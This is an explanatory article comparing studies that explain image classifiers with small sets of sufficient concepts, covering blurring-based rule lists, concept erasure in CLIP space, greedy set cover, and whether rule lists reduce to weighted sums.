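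Someone has to supply the outlines and names. ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs, already has them for 150 kinds of object and part. The team also wanted to study CUB-200, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and Stanford Cars, which has 16,185 photographs of 196 car models. Neither has full outlines of this kind, so the team drew them by hand on 15% of the photographs in each class. A program then copied the names to the rest:

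1. Find the hand-labelled photograph of the same class that is most similar to the new one, judging by the network's internal features.
2. Divide the new photograph into 60 small regions of similar colour.
3. Match the centre of each region to a point in the labelled photograph, using both the features and the layout of the two pictures.
4. Give the region the name of the part at that point.

The program misnames some regions. When Rathore and Tadepalli tried the same procedure on photographs whose correct part names they already had, it named 84% of the regions correctly on average, and 95% for sports cars. Such mistakes can create variety in the rules that doesn't come from the classifier. For example, if the program calls a bird's chest a wing in one photograph, a new rule may appear.

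Once the pieces have names, the team applies the same kind of sufficiency test that Shitole and colleagues applied to patches. It blurs everything outside a set of objects, and the set passes if it keeps at least 95% of the original class score, whereas Shitole and colleagues required 90%.

The team softens the edges of the blurred area, because a sharp cut-out in the shape of a bed could reveal the bed even when its pixels are hidden. The team then uses a beam search to look for the minimal sufficient sets of each photograph.

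Vasu and colleagues join all the minimal sufficient sets of one photograph with "or" and call the result its complete explanation. They prove that their search finds every such set if it is wide enough and the score never falls as more objects become visible. In their experiments, the search kept only three candidates at each step, so it may have missed some sets.

### Choosing rules that cover a class

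Each bedroom photograph now has its own list of minimal sufficient sets. The next step is to choose as few sets as possible so that every photograph has at least one of them on its list. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so both studies use a greedy shortcut that repeatedly picks the set that covers the most remaining photographs.

Six invented bedrooms are enough to see how it works:

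| Photograph | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| 1 | wall and bed; wall and sofa |
| 2 | bed; wall and sofa |
| 3 | bed; wall and sofa |
| 4 | bed; curtain and lamp |
| 5 | bed; curtain and lamp |
| 6 | curtain and lamp |

The method goes through three rounds:

1. "Bed" accounts for four photographs (2, 3, 4 and 5). "Wall and sofa" and "curtain and lamp" account for three each, and "wall and bed" for one. The method picks "bed".
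2. Photographs 1 and 6 remain. Each of the other rules accounts for one of them, so there is a tie. Suppose the method picks "wall and sofa", which covers photograph 1.
3. Only photograph 6 remains, and "curtain and lamp" covers it.

The explanation of the class is then "bed, or wall and sofa, or curtain and lamp". But two rules would have been enough, because "wall and sofa" covers the first three photographs and "curtain and lamp" covers the last three. The greedy method didn't find this shorter list because it started with "bed", which looked best at that point.

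The shorter list isn't obviously the better explanation, though. It leaves out the bed, which is enough by itself in four of the six photographs. Which objects end up in the explanation can also depend on how ties are broken. If the method had picked "wall and bed" in the second-round tie, the list would have been the same length but would not have included the sofa.

According to Vasu and colleagues, the greedy method's list is at most ln N times as long as the shortest possible one, where N is the number of photographs and ln is the natural logarithm. For 500 photographs that factor is about 6.2, so a class with a greedy list of 20 rules might need only four. No fast method can guarantee a much better factor in every case. The team found that the greedy method works well in practice, but the number of rules it returns is only an upper limit on the number a class needs.

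The percentage next to each rule is the share of the class for which the rule is a minimal sufficient set. In the invented example, the three chosen rules get 67%, 50% and 50%, which add up to more than 100% because photographs 2 to 5 each fall under two of the chosen rules.

### How well the rules carry over to new photographs

A greedy list covers all the photographs used to build it, so the interesting figure is its coverage of photographs the team had set aside. A new photograph counts as covered if one of its own minimal sufficient sets is on the list. For the rule "bed" to cover a new bedroom photograph, the bed must pass the 95% test in that photograph.

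*Beyond Local Explanations* reports the following average coverage across the classes of each collection, with the standard deviation between classes in brackets:

| Collection | VGG19 | ResNet101 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K (scenes) | 48.5% (25.9) | 53.5% (25.3) | 52.1% (27.5) |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 56.7% (12.0) | 59.2% (11.2) | 58.3% (12.4) |
| Stanford Cars | 98.5% (1.7) | 99.3% (1.3) | 97.2% (3.3) |

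The share of new photographs that the rules cover varies greatly between collections but little between networks. The rules for cars cover nearly every new photograph, while those for scenes miss about half. The large standard deviations for scenes mean that coverage is much higher for some scene classes than for others.

The result for cars is less impressive than it looks, partly because the lists of rules are long. The team singles out one car model, the 2012 Aston Martin Virage Coupe, because 17 rules covered all its photographs, old and new. Stanford Cars has about 42 training photographs per model on average. If this model has about that many, there is one rule for every two or three training photographs, so the list barely summarizes them.

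The other reason is the small vocabulary. The team used nine names for the parts of a car, including "background", and nine names can form only 2⁹ − 1 = 511 sets. The 150 names of ADE20K can form more than 560,000 sets of three names or fewer. A rule covers a new photograph only if exactly the same set appears there, which is much more likely when there are few possible sets.

A small vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, since the birds also had nine names and their coverage stayed below 60%. The team points out that car parts are rigid, so a headlight looks much the same across photographs. Beds in ADE20K can look very different from one another and still share a name. Misclassified photographs may also affect coverage. In a chart for the class "kitchen", the uncovered part consists of test photographs that the network misclassified. If the averages also count such photographs as uncovered,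 the coverage figures partly measure the classifier's accuracy.

A reviewer of *Beyond Local Explanations* asked how the greedy lists compare with rules chosen at random or by how often they occur. The published paper does not include this comparison, which would have been useful because a random list drawn from 511 possible sets might also cover many cars.

A rule that looks important in training can cover few new photographs. With ResNet101, the rule "background, cabinet and wall" covered 15% of the training kitchens but 3% of the test kitchens. An auditor who had only the training figures would have thought it was one of the network's main reasons for the label.

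### What the bedroom rules mean

The 2026 study used ADE20K again and added Pascal-Parts, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the parts of objects. Vasu and colleagues trained two networks, VGG-19 and ViT-B. ViT-B is a vision transformer, a newer design that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. On average, the networks correctly classified about 90% of the validation photographs, which were not used to build the rules.

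The minimal sufficient sets typically had about three concepts. For "street" and "bedroom", the two classes whose curves the study shows, 20 rules covered about 85% of the validation photographs, and further rules added little. The year before, the team had found 49–54% coverage for scenes, averaged over all scene classes. The 2026 study kept only the ten largest classes and shows coverage for two of them, so its higher figure isn't evidence that the method improved.

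Joined into a formula, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the six most common bedroom rules are, from shortest to longest:

wall (4%) ∨ bed (26%) ∨ (sofa ∧ wall) (5%) ∨ (background ∧ wall) (7%) ∨ (bed ∧ wall) (25%) ∨ (bed ∧ floor ∧ wall) (3%)

These six rules cover at most 70% of the bedrooms, and probably less because some photographs may fall under more than one of them. Two rules account for most of the coverage, and many rare ones account for the rest.

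In ordinary logic, "A, or A and B" means the same as "A", so logicians say that A absorbs "A and B". "Wall" would absorb all four longer rules, and the formula would shrink to "bed or wall", which would be true of almost any room in a house.

Vasu and colleagues don't simplify in this way because each rule records a minimal sufficient set, and the bed alone was not enough in the photographs under "wall and bed". A reviewer suggested such a simplification for *Beyond Local Explanations*. The team replied that simplifying made the formulas about 80% shorter but kept only 34% of the test coverage. They also wanted to keep unusual combinations, which may reveal that a network relies on something irrelevant.

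A better way to shorten the list is to absorb shorter rules into longer ones instead. If the score never falls as more objects become visible, then in any photograph where the bed alone or the wall alone is enough, the two together are enough too. "Wall and bed" would then be sufficient in up to 55% of the bedrooms, and "wall, floor and bed" in up to 58%, provided the photographs contain those things, so one rule could replace four.

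The method never makes this trade, because it accepts a rule for a photograph only if the set of concepts is minimal there. This requirement keeps the wall and floor out of the explanation in photographs where the bed was enough, but it also makes the list longer. The number of rules therefore partly reflects a decision to list exactly the concepts needed for each photograph.

Rathore and Tadepalli give an example of how much such choices matter, using rules about how parts relate to one another in the picture. For a bird, the rule "head and body" might cover 19% of the photographs, while "head above body" covers 54%. The second rule covers more, even though it sounds stricter, because it can also come from longer sets such as "head, body and tail". In their tests, such rules covered more photographs of birds and cars than rules about parts alone, but not more ImageNet photographs.

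### Why a rule does not guarantee the class

Contrary to the abstract of the 2026 study, satisfying one of these formulas does not guarantee a high score for the class. A photograph of a kitchen with a wall satisfies the bedroom formula, but the network almost certainly doesn't classify every such photograph as a bedroom.

Vasu and colleagues can guarantee only that each rule is sufficient in the photographs it came from, when everything else in them is blurred. In 4% of the bedrooms, the wall was enough by itself. But each of those walls had its own colour, texture and shape, and the word "wall" leaves out those details. Another photograph may have a different wall, or a stove that counts towards "kitchen".

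Logicians have a stricter notion that does carry over to new cases. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) defines a global abductive explanation as a set of feature values that fixes the class for every possible input. In symbols,

for all x: π(x) → κ(x) = c

where π(x) means that the input x has those values and κ(x) is the class that the model gives it. If "bed" met this standard for "bedroom", every input with a bed would be a bedroom, and "bed" really would absorb "wall and bed". None of the rules in the two studies has to pass such a test.

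A rule with a percentage is therefore best read as a description of a group of photographs. "Wall and bed, 25%" means that in a quarter of the bedrooms examined, the wall and the bed together were enough and neither was enough alone. This is useful to an auditor checking what the network has relied on, but much less useful to someone predicting the label of a new photograph. They would have to run the network on blurred copies of the photograph to find out whether it belongs to the group.

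Rathore and Tadepalli acknowledge that their explanations are not surrogate models (simple models that could replace the network), because the same explanation may hold for several classes.

### One ordered list for all classes

Overlap between classes makes the lists less informative. In an illustration by Vasu and colleagues, the rule "wall and floor" covers about a third of the photographs in each of two room classes. A reader who sees it in both lists learns little about why the network chose one room over the other.

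Their solution is a single ordered list in which every rule points to one class. To use it, a reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that matches. The procedure for building it is again greedy:

1. For each candidate rule, take the photographs it accounts for that no earlier rule has covered, and count how many the network put in each class.
2. Assign the rule to the most common of these classes, and count the other photographs as errors.
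3. Add the rule with the fewest errors to the list. If several are equal, take the one that accounts for the most photographs.
4. Remove the photographs it accounts for, and repeat until no rule accounts for a new one.
5. End with a default, which gives any remaining photograph the most common class overall.

Suppose the six invented bedrooms are joined by four living rooms, in which the only minimal sufficient set is "wall and sofa". This rule now accounts for three bedrooms and four living rooms, so choosing it first would cause three errors. "Bed" causes none and accounts for four photographs, so it goes first. "Wall and bed" and "curtain and lamp" come next, with one new photograph each and no errors. By then all the bedrooms are gone, and "wall and sofa" can safely point to "living room":

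| Order | Rule | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bed | bedroom |
| 2 | wall and bed | bedroom |
| 3 | curtain and lamp | bedroom |
| 4 | wall and sofa | living room |
| 5 | anything else | bedroom |

The list classifies all ten photographs correctly, but its rules no longer make sense on their own. "Wall and sofa" was a reason for "bedroom" in the earlier list and is now a reason for "living room", but only for photographs that none of the first three rules matched.

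Vasu and colleagues proved that their procedure will find an ordered list of these rules that makes no errors on the photographs used to build it, if such a list exists. Their proof limits the list's length only to the number of candidate rules or the number of photographs, whichever is smaller, so it does not guarantee that the list will be short.

### How faithful the rules are to the network

To check the ordered list, Vasu and colleagues measured how often it gave the same class as the network on validation photographs. They checked the single-class explanations with two measures of fidelity. For the first, they removed all the concepts in a photograph's explanation and recorded the fraction of the original score that remained, which should be small. For the second, they kept only one minimal sufficient set, in which case the fraction should be close to 1.

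| Collection | Network | Ordered list agrees with network | Score left after removing all the concepts | Score left with one set alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | VGG-19 | 73.5% | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| ADE20K | ViT-B | 75.7% | 0.31 | 1.03 |
| Pascal-Parts | VGG-19 | 50.3% | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Pascal-Parts | ViT-B | 53.5% | 0.34 | 0.96 |

The figures in the last column are good but unsurprising, because the search accepts a set only if it keeps at least 95% of the score. The value of 1.03 means that, on average, ViT-B gave the class a slightly higher score when given one sufficient set than when given the whole photograph. Vasu and colleagues explain that hiding an object can raise the score if the object is strong evidence for another class. This is reasonable, but it conflicts with their assumption that the score typically rises as more objects become visible. The proof that the search can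 find every minimal sufficient set depends on that assumption, and so does merging "bed" into "wall and bed".

With all the listed concepts removed, VGG-19 kept 11% of its score on ADE20K on average, while ViT-B kept 31%. The transformer must be using evidence that the rules don't mention. Vasu and colleagues suggest that a longer search would find more of it. The evidence could also be something that the vocabulary has no name for, and then a longer search would not help. Results also varied widely between photographs. The standard deviation for ViT-B on ADE20K was 0.38, larger than the average.

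The agreement figures are the most direct test of whether the rules capture the network's decisions. The ordered list gives a different class from the network about a quarter of the time on scenes, and about half the time on Pascal-Parts, perhaps because different animals share part names such as "head" and "leg".

The list for scenes reproduces 75.7% of the network's decisions, the best of the four results. Vasu and colleagues note that the networks are about 90% accurate and conclude that the list explains about 85% of the model's behaviour. They seem to have divided 75.7 by 90, which gives 84%. That would make sense only if the list could score no higher than 90%, but they score it on agreement with the network, even where the network is wrong, so a perfect list would score 100%. Their 85% is also unrelated to the other 85% in the study, which is the coverage that 20 rules achieved for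 streets and bedrooms.

Whether any of these lists counts as short depends on the reader. Vasu and colleagues describe their explanations as an order of magnitude smaller than the data they summarize, or roughly one rule for every ten photographs. In *GLARE*, Vasu and Mangannavar (2026) expect that a faithful explanation of a large network might need thousands of rules. They no longer ask people to read the list, and instead let them query it in plain language.

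## How few explanations cover a class when concepts are erased inside the model

Much shorter lists seem possible. Canizales and colleagues found that ten or fewer sets of concepts could account for every image in most of the groups they studied, even though a single image often had hundreds of sets. They removed concepts from h, the list of numbers the network uses to represent an image, and checked whether the label changed. This method doesn't require outlining objects in the image, but the team had to work out how h represents a concept like "harbour".

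### A direction for every word

CLIP places pictures and words in the same space, so the team could find a direction for each word from text alone. They put each word into about 70 captions, such as "a photo of a harbour" and "a sketch of a harbour", and averaged CLIP's outputs for them. Because CLIP tends to put captions and pictures in separate parts of its space, they also subtracted the average word direction from each word direction, and did the same with CLIP's outputs for the pictures.

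The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine similarity between the image and the concept's direction. It is negative when the image points away from the concept, as a photograph of a car may point away from "flight". The team treats a negative strength as information the network could use, so their sets record whether each concept is positive or negative in the image.

Other networks have their own spaces. For ResNet18 and VGG19, two older image classifiers, the team ran the same training images through the network and through CLIP and fitted a linear map between the results:

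W · h + d ≈ CLIP's representation of the same image

They fitted another map from CLIP's space back to ResNet18's. To erase "harbour" from a ship photograph, they map ResNet18's representation h into CLIP's space, erase the concept there, map the result back, and use ResNet18's last layer to score the classes.

The round trip loses information, especially for VGG19, whose 4,096 numbers must pass through CLIP's 512. It can also bring back much of what the team erased. In one check on images with wheels, the score from a separately trained wheel detector fell from 0.92 to 0.79 after the erasure, where 1 means wheels are present. The team required only that this score fall, so "weakened" might be a better word than "erased" in such cases.

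The vocabulary began as about 13,000 common words from image captions. The team removed near-duplicates, words without a clear meaning of their own, and words too similar to the class names. For each network, they then kept the 150 to 300 words with the largest average strengths, positive or negative.

### What counts as sufficient

Let b be a list with a 1 for each concept the team keeps and a 0 for each one it erases. For an image with the label k, the definitions are:

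- A set X is sufficient if the label is k for **every** b that keeps all of X.
- A set X is contrastive if the label changes for **some** b that keeps everything outside X.

Canizales and colleagues look for minimal sets of both kinds. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) also requires sufficient sets to be minimal, but its concepts don't need names and it presents them as a heatmap. The team needs the names to count how often the same set appears in different images.

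Under this definition, X is sufficient only if the network still predicts k whichever concepts outside X are erased. With 300 concepts and two of them in X, there are 2²⁹⁸ combinations of erasures to check. The team avoids checking them all by assuming that the network's last stage is monotone, meaning that restoring an erased concept never changes the label from k to another class. Under this assumption, if the network predicts k with everything outside X erased, it also predicts k when any of those concepts are restored. One forward pass (a single run of the network) is therefore enough to test whether X is sufficient.

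The assumption is only partly true. For each group of images, the team took the 50 most common sets of each kind, tried them on five images each and restored ten random concepts one at a time. The label stayed the same in 99% of checks for the best group and 53% for the worst, which consisted of rivers that ResNet18 had mistaken for annual crops. Many of the "sufficient" sets are therefore sufficient when nearly all other concepts are erased, but are not guaranteed to be sufficient in other combinations. The rules that Vasu and colleagues found by blurring have the same limitation.

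Minimal contrastive sets don't depend on the assumption. If erasing only part of X changed the label, that part would be a contrastive set and X would not be minimal. So within a minimal set X, only erasing all of X can change the label, and testing that again takes one pass.

### Three ways to erase a concept

Concept directions overlap, which makes it harder to erase one concept without affecting another. Suppose "harbour" is the direction (1, 0), "sea" is (0.6, 0.8) and the image is the point (2, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the image a score of 2 for each concept. Setting the image's first number to zero erases "harbour" and leaves (0, 1), but it also cuts the score for "sea" from 2 to 0.8.

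The team's own method, Ortho, moves the image to (0, 2.5), where "harbour" scores 0 and "sea" still scores 2. In general, it finds the smallest change that gives every concept its target score:

r = z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − t)

Here z is the original image and r is the edited one. The columns of C are the concept directions, and t lists the target scores (0 for erased concepts and the old score for the rest). G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of CᵀC, which corrects for the overlap between directions.

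SpLiCE, an existing method, rebuilds the image as a weighted sum of a few concept directions, with no negative weights, and leaves out the erased concepts. The rebuilt image is only an approximation. With VGG19, it often got a different label from the original even before the team erased any concepts, so they didn't use SpLiCE with that network.

LEACE, another existing method, learns from images labelled as having or lacking a concept. It then makes the smallest change that stops any linear classifier from detecting the concept. Each new combination of concepts requires a new calculation. Testing a small sufficient set means erasing almost the whole vocabulary, and the team found hardly any sufficient sets with LEACE within their limits. Nearly all the sets they found with it were contrastive, which often require erasing only one or two concepts.

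### How the two kinds of set determine each other

One of the searches uses a duality from *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020). Suppose a bedroom image has three concepts, bed, wall and sofa, and its minimal sufficient sets are {bed} and {wall, sofa}.

Changing the label requires breaking both sufficient sets, which means erasing a and either b or c. The minimal contrastive sets are therefore {a, b} and {a, c}. Erasing {b, c} wouldn't change the label, because a would remain.

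The same reasoning works in reverse. Preserving the label requires keeping at least one member of {a, b} and at least one of {a, c}. Keeping a is enough, since it is in both sets, and so is keeping b and c together. This gives {a} and {b, c} again. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection, and each kind of explanation consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other kind.

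This relies on monotonicity too. Kelly and Chockler restate a result that in monotone classifiers, every sufficient explanation shares a member with every necessary, or contrastive, one. If the two sets had nothing in common, erasing the contrastive set would change the label while leaving the sufficient set intact. Some of the remaining concepts would then have to count against the class, which monotonicity rules out.

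### Three ways to search

The simplest search tries each concept alone and then every pair, skipping pairs that contain a concept already found to be enough by itself. With 300 concepts, there are up to 45,150 sets to try. The team stopped at pairs to keep the running time manageable.

The hitting-set search uses the duality to find longer sets. On the bedroom example it could go like this:

1. Keep no concepts at all. The label changes, so erasing all three is enough to change it. Put concepts back as long as the label stays changed. The wall can return, but the bed and the sofa can't, so {bed, sofa} is a minimal contrastive set.
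2. Keep one member of that set, the bed. The label survives, so {bed} is a minimal sufficient set.
3. Look for another way to hit {bed, sofa} that doesn't include the bed, and keep only the sofa. The label changes, so {bed, wall} is contrastive, and no smaller part of it is enough.
4. Hit both contrastive sets without the bed, by keeping the wall and the sofa. The label survives, so {wall, sofa} is sufficient.
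5. Every other set that hits both contrastive sets contains one of the sufficient sets already found, so the search is complete.

With hundreds of concepts the search is nowhere near complete when it stops, and the team limited it to 250 rounds per image.

Their third search looks for sets that many images share. It pools the sets that the hitting-set search found in any image of a group and tries each one on all the other images in the group. If a set works on an image, the program removes any concepts the set doesn't need and adds the result to that image's list. With Ortho, this took about five hours on average for 700 images, while the hitting-set search took five to ten minutes.

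### The images and the networks

The team tested five models on images from two collections: RIVAL10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and EuroSAT, which has satellite images of ten types of land. One model was CLIP itself, which picks the class whose caption direction is closest to the image. The other four were one version of ResNet18 and one of VGG19 for each collection.

They explained groups of images that a model treats in the same way, and called each group a behaviour. One behaviour might be the cars that ResNet18 labels correctly, and another might be the lakes that VGG19 mistakes for pasture. Each group had at most 700 images.

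The team left out any image whose label stayed the same with the whole vocabulary erased, because no set of these words could explain it. In tests of CLIP with 150 words, each erasure method could explain at least 75% of the images, but an image was kept only if it passed with every method in use. Coverage of 100% therefore means all the images that the vocabulary could explain, which may be well short of the whole class.

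### Hundreds of explanations for one image

With Ortho, the searches found the following average numbers of sufficient sets per image:

| Images | Network | Hitting-set search | After trying sets from other images | Single concepts and pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | ResNet18 | 42.5 | 547.7 | 216.2 |
| Cats | VGG19 | 62.6 | 713.6 | 167.0 |
| Trucks given another label | ResNet18 | 28.6 | 87.7 | 614.4 |
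| Lakes labelled as pasture | VGG19 | 194.9 | 10,233.8 | 3.8 |

The number of working sets found for cars rises from about 43 to 548 once the team also tries sets from other cars. Searching one image at a time had missed most of the sets that work for that image. This affects any estimate of how many rules a class needs, because two images can seem to have different reasons just because the search found different sets for them.

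Duality helps to explain why the numbers are so large. If a network keeps its label as long as at least one concept survives from each of ten separate pairs, those pairs are its ten minimal contrastive sets. A minimal sufficient set takes one concept from each pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. A person could learn the ten pairs quickly and would not need the list of sufficient sets.

Words with similar meanings add to the number of explanations. For the lakes that VGG19 labelled as pasture, erasing "sea" changed the label in every image, "ocean" in 99%, and "fog" and "mist" in 98% each. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) lists redundant explanations and their exponential number among the field's known problems. It proposes keeping one explanation from each group of equivalent ones. In the lake example, "sea" could replace the other three with hardly any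 loss.

### A few explanations for the whole group

Canizales and colleagues searched for a short list with a greedy method much like that of Vasu and colleagues. In the four groups they discuss most, at least one erasure method reached full coverage with five sets or fewer, and the others reliably did so with ten. Across the wider range of groups, they report that ten or fewer sets were enough in most cases.

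These figures mix sufficient and contrastive sets, and only the sufficient sets are rules in the sense used so far. But sufficient sets also did well when the team used Ortho and tried every set on every image.

The most common sufficient sets with Ortho show why short lists can work:

| Images | Model | Most common sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| Annual crops | ResNet18 | plate (99%); tennis and box (98%) |
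| Frogs | CLIP | reptile (94%); snail and negative wheat (57%) |
| Cars | ResNet18 | negative flight (88%); taxi (86%); drive and negative pet (85%) |
| Deer | CLIP | hunting (74%); wildlife (64%); rack and forest (62%) |
| Cats | VGG19 | milk (57%); steak and smoke (11%); steak and owl (9%); wild (9%) |

Some of these words are hard to connect with the class, but coverage depends on the shares. A short list can cover the class even when each image has hundreds of working sets, because it needs to include only one of them per image. Having many sets even helps if some of them recur across images. The three sets for cars miss 12%, 14% and 15% of the images. If these misses were independent, all three would fail in 0.12 × 0.14 × 0.15 = 0.25% of the images, or about two in 700.

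The short lists depend on a very uneven distribution, in which a few sets apply to almost every image and thousands apply to only a handful. Having many sets per image isn't enough to produce a short list. If each image had 500 sets drawn at random from a pool of 10,000, any one set would cover 5% of the images and ten would cover about 40%. The common sets are also specific to their group. When the team mixed several groups, the share of images each set covered dropped sharply.

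The cats don't quite fit the claim about five sets. If the table lists the most common sets, the first four cover at most 86% of the cats and a fifth adds at most 9%, for a total of at most 95%. The contrastive sets for cats fall short by a similar margin or more. Either the published lists omit some common sets or the cats need at least six, with ten still possible.

Some of the groups of mistakes are also so small that full coverage means little. The shares published for deer that VGG19 mistook for cars are all multiples of 20%, which suggests there were five photographs. The shares for the mislabelled trucks fit a group of 40. With a group that size, ten sets would be one for every four photographs, which hardly summarises them. The evidence from correctly labelled cars and cats is much stronger.

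### Short sets and stable lists

Sets of one or two concepts generally covered more images than longer sets, and the team concludes that there is little need to search for long ones. The search may exaggerate the difference because it checks all the short sets in every image but only some of the long ones. Two long sets also count as the same only if they match in every concept and every sign.

There are exceptions. "Fog, smoke, comet and duck" covered 96% of the lakes labelled as pasture, while "fog and smoke" covered 56%. These figures are difficult to reconcile with minimality. They add up to 152%, so the two sets must overlap on at least 52% of the images. The set of four can't be minimal for those images, because two of its members are enough. The program removes unnecessary concepts one at a time, which guarantees a minimal set only if the classifier is monotone. The coverage figures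 may also include images where a set is sufficient but not minimal. In either case, Canizales and colleagues would be counting coverage less strictly than Vasu and colleagues, who credit a rule only where it is minimal.

To test whether the common sets depend on the choice of images, the team randomly split each group in half and compared the top one to five sets from each half. It scored agreement as the number of sets on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five that share four sets score 4/6, or 0.67, and lists that share three score 0.43. The team reports that the most common sets were stable in most cases. Agreement was consistently high for LEACE when the search covered single concepts and pairs, but some other combinations of erasure method and search scored zero.

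As they argue, such agreement would be very unlikely by chance, given the thousands of possible sets. But a set that works for 90% of a group will almost inevitably top both lists. The test shows that the lists are repeatable, but not how many images the best sets from one half would cover in the other.

### Ten sets or twenty rules

Vasu and colleagues needed 20 rules to cover about 85% of unseen streets and bedrooms. Several differences could explain why their lists are longer:

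| | Vasu and colleagues | Canizales and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they remove | Pixels, by blurring | Directions in the representation |
| Test for a sufficient set | 95% of the class score remains | The label stays the same |
| Vocabulary | Objects and parts outlined in the photograph | 150 to 300 general words, with positive or negative strength |
| Classes | Scenes | Animals, vehicles and types of land |
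| Images used to measure coverage | Held-out images | The images that supplied the sets |
| Sets tried on other images | No | Yes |

The choice of images used to measure coverage probably matters most. A long enough greedy list always covers the images it was built from, so covering 85% of held-out images is a harder test. In *Beyond Local Explanations*, one rule for kitchens covered 15% of the training images but only 3% of the test images.

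But held-out images can't explain the whole difference. The six most common bedroom rules cover at most 70% of the images they came from, and every other rule on the list covers less than 3%. Even on those images, reaching 85% would take about a dozen rules from the list, while Canizales and colleagues pass 85% for cars with a single set.

The looser test for sufficiency is part of the reason, because more sets qualify in each image and more images share one. Trying every set on every image has a similar effect. Some bedrooms that seemed to need a rare rule may also have had a common one that Vasu and colleagues' narrower search missed. They could check this by testing each of their rules on every photograph that contains the objects in that rule.

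The list of rules is shorter partly because it uses broader words. A single word like "reptile" may stand for skin, eyes and posture together, whereas a vocabulary of visible parts would need several rules. The team had removed words that were too close to the class names, but some remained: "reptile" nearly describes a frog, and a taxi is a kind of car.

Blurring a picture also removes different things than erasing concepts inside the network does. Canizales and colleagues used an image generator to remove concepts from pictures, for example by replacing the sea and freight around a ship with a white background. Erasing sea and freight inside the network changed the label, but 96% of the edited pictures, across several classes, kept their labels. The representations of the edited pictures still had positive strengths for the concepts no longer visible. The network, or the map to CLIP, may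 be inferring the sea from the ship. A rule that contains "sea" can therefore mean that visible water mattered, or only that the representation of a ship resembles that of the sea.

Despite these differences, both studies found a few common sets and many rare ones. This is good evidence against the idea that every image in a class needs its own rule. A single rule may be enough for some classes, such as ResNet18's annual crops, where one word was sufficient in 99% of the images. One rule is far too few for scenes described by their objects, where a dozen or more is a better estimate under the strict test. None of these numbers is a minimum for the class itself, because greedy lists can be longer than necessary and a different vocabulary would give different lists.

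A fairer comparison would be fairly easy because Canizales and colleagues already divide their images into halves. They could choose ten sets from one half and count how many images those sets cover in the other, including the images that the vocabulary can't explain.

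## Several rules or one weighted sum?

The lists so far consist of conjunctions, rules that join concepts with "and". A rule can also count concepts. For example, a classifier might give one point each for a bed, a wall, a lamp, a curtain and a pillow, and output "bedroom" if the total is at least three. This is a single weighted-sum rule, and it is easy to remember. But in a photograph with all five things, any three of them form a minimal sufficient set, so there are ten such sets. With nine things and a threshold of five, there are 126.

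Two photographs can also have different explanations even though the classifier applies this one rule to both. If one shows only the bed, wall and lamp, and another shows only the bed, curtain and pillow, each has one minimal sufficient set, and the two sets differ.

The number of conjunctions that it takes to cover the class depends on how much the photographs show. If every possible combination occurs, the figures for the five-point classifier are:

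| Things visible in each photograph | Minimal sufficient sets per photograph | Fewest conjunctions that cover the class |
|---|---|---|
| three of the five | 1 | 10 |
| four of the five | 4 | 3 |
| all five | 10 | 1 |

This may be another reason why Canizales and colleagues found shorter lists than Vasu and colleagues did. Canizales and colleagues gave every image a strength for every concept in the vocabulary, which is closer to the bottom row. A bedroom photograph contains only some of the objects that could count towards "bedroom".

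### Telling an "or" from a sum

Some lists of rules can't come from a weighted sum. Take four concepts, a, b, c and d, and compare a classifier that needs any two of them with one that needs either a and b or c and d:

| Concepts kept | "At least two of the four" | "a and b, or c and d" |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | yes | yes |
| c and d | yes | yes |
| a and c | yes | no |
| b and d | yes | no |

The weighted sum has six minimal sufficient sets, because any pair is sufficient, while the true "or" has only two. So having many explanations doesn't mean that a class has many rules.

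The bottom two rows suggest a test. Find a photograph with two sufficient sets that have nothing in common, swap half of one for half of the other, and see whether the score survives. Suppose the concepts have weights and the total must exceed a threshold t. Since both original sets pass,

w(a) + w(b) > t and w(c) + w(d) > t

so the four weights add up to more than 2t. If both mixed sets failed, then

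w(a) + w(c) ≤ t and w(b) + w(d) ≤ t

and the same four weights would add up to 2t or less, which is impossible. Two failed mixes therefore rule out a weighted sum of these concepts.

One failed mix does not rule out a single weighted sum. If a and c each have weight 3, b and d each have weight 1, and the threshold is 3, both original sets pass with a score of 4. The mix of a and c also passes, with 6, and only the mix of b and d fails, with 2.

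The argument is a small case of Elgot's theorem, which *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (Lozin, Razgon and colleagues, 2018) uses to study weighted sums with a threshold. Under this theorem, a yes-or-no rule can be written as such a sum unless some list of passing sets and an equally long list of failing sets contain each concept the same number of times. Each list must have at least two entries, and sets may be repeated. *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (2026) uses the case of two passing and two failing sets to show that certain functions are not weighted sums. A mix that still passes proves much less, because a larger collection of sets might still rule out a sum.

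Lozin and colleagues also cite a simpler criterion for formulas that mention each concept only once. A weighted sum can reproduce such a formula exactly when the formula can be built by adding one concept at a time with "and" or "or". For example, a weighted sum can reproduce "bed, or wall and sofa" by giving two points to the bed and one each to the wall and sofa, with a threshold of two. No weighted sum can reproduce "bed and lamp, or wall and sofa", because that formula joins two pairs and can't be built one concept at a time.

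The mixing test is an illustration, not an established method, and its result on a real network would depend on what counts as failing. If failing means that the label changes, one mix might be labelled "kitchen" and the other "living room". Separate weighted sums for the three classes can produce that result without any "or". The test should therefore use the raw class score, or its lead over one fixed rival. The fact that each class has a single weight vector at the last layer doesn't show that the class is one weighted sum of concepts, because earlier layers may already have combined them.

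### When a weighted sum has only one explanation

The weights matter as much as the form of the rule. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, give a quick way to find a smallest sufficient set of features for any weighted-sum classifier. A set is sufficient if fixing the values of its features guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take.

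1. For each feature, work out how far the total would fall if that feature took its least favourable value.
2. Work out how far below the threshold the total would be if every feature did so. The chosen features must make up more than this shortfall.
3. Pick features in order, starting with the largest fall, until they do.

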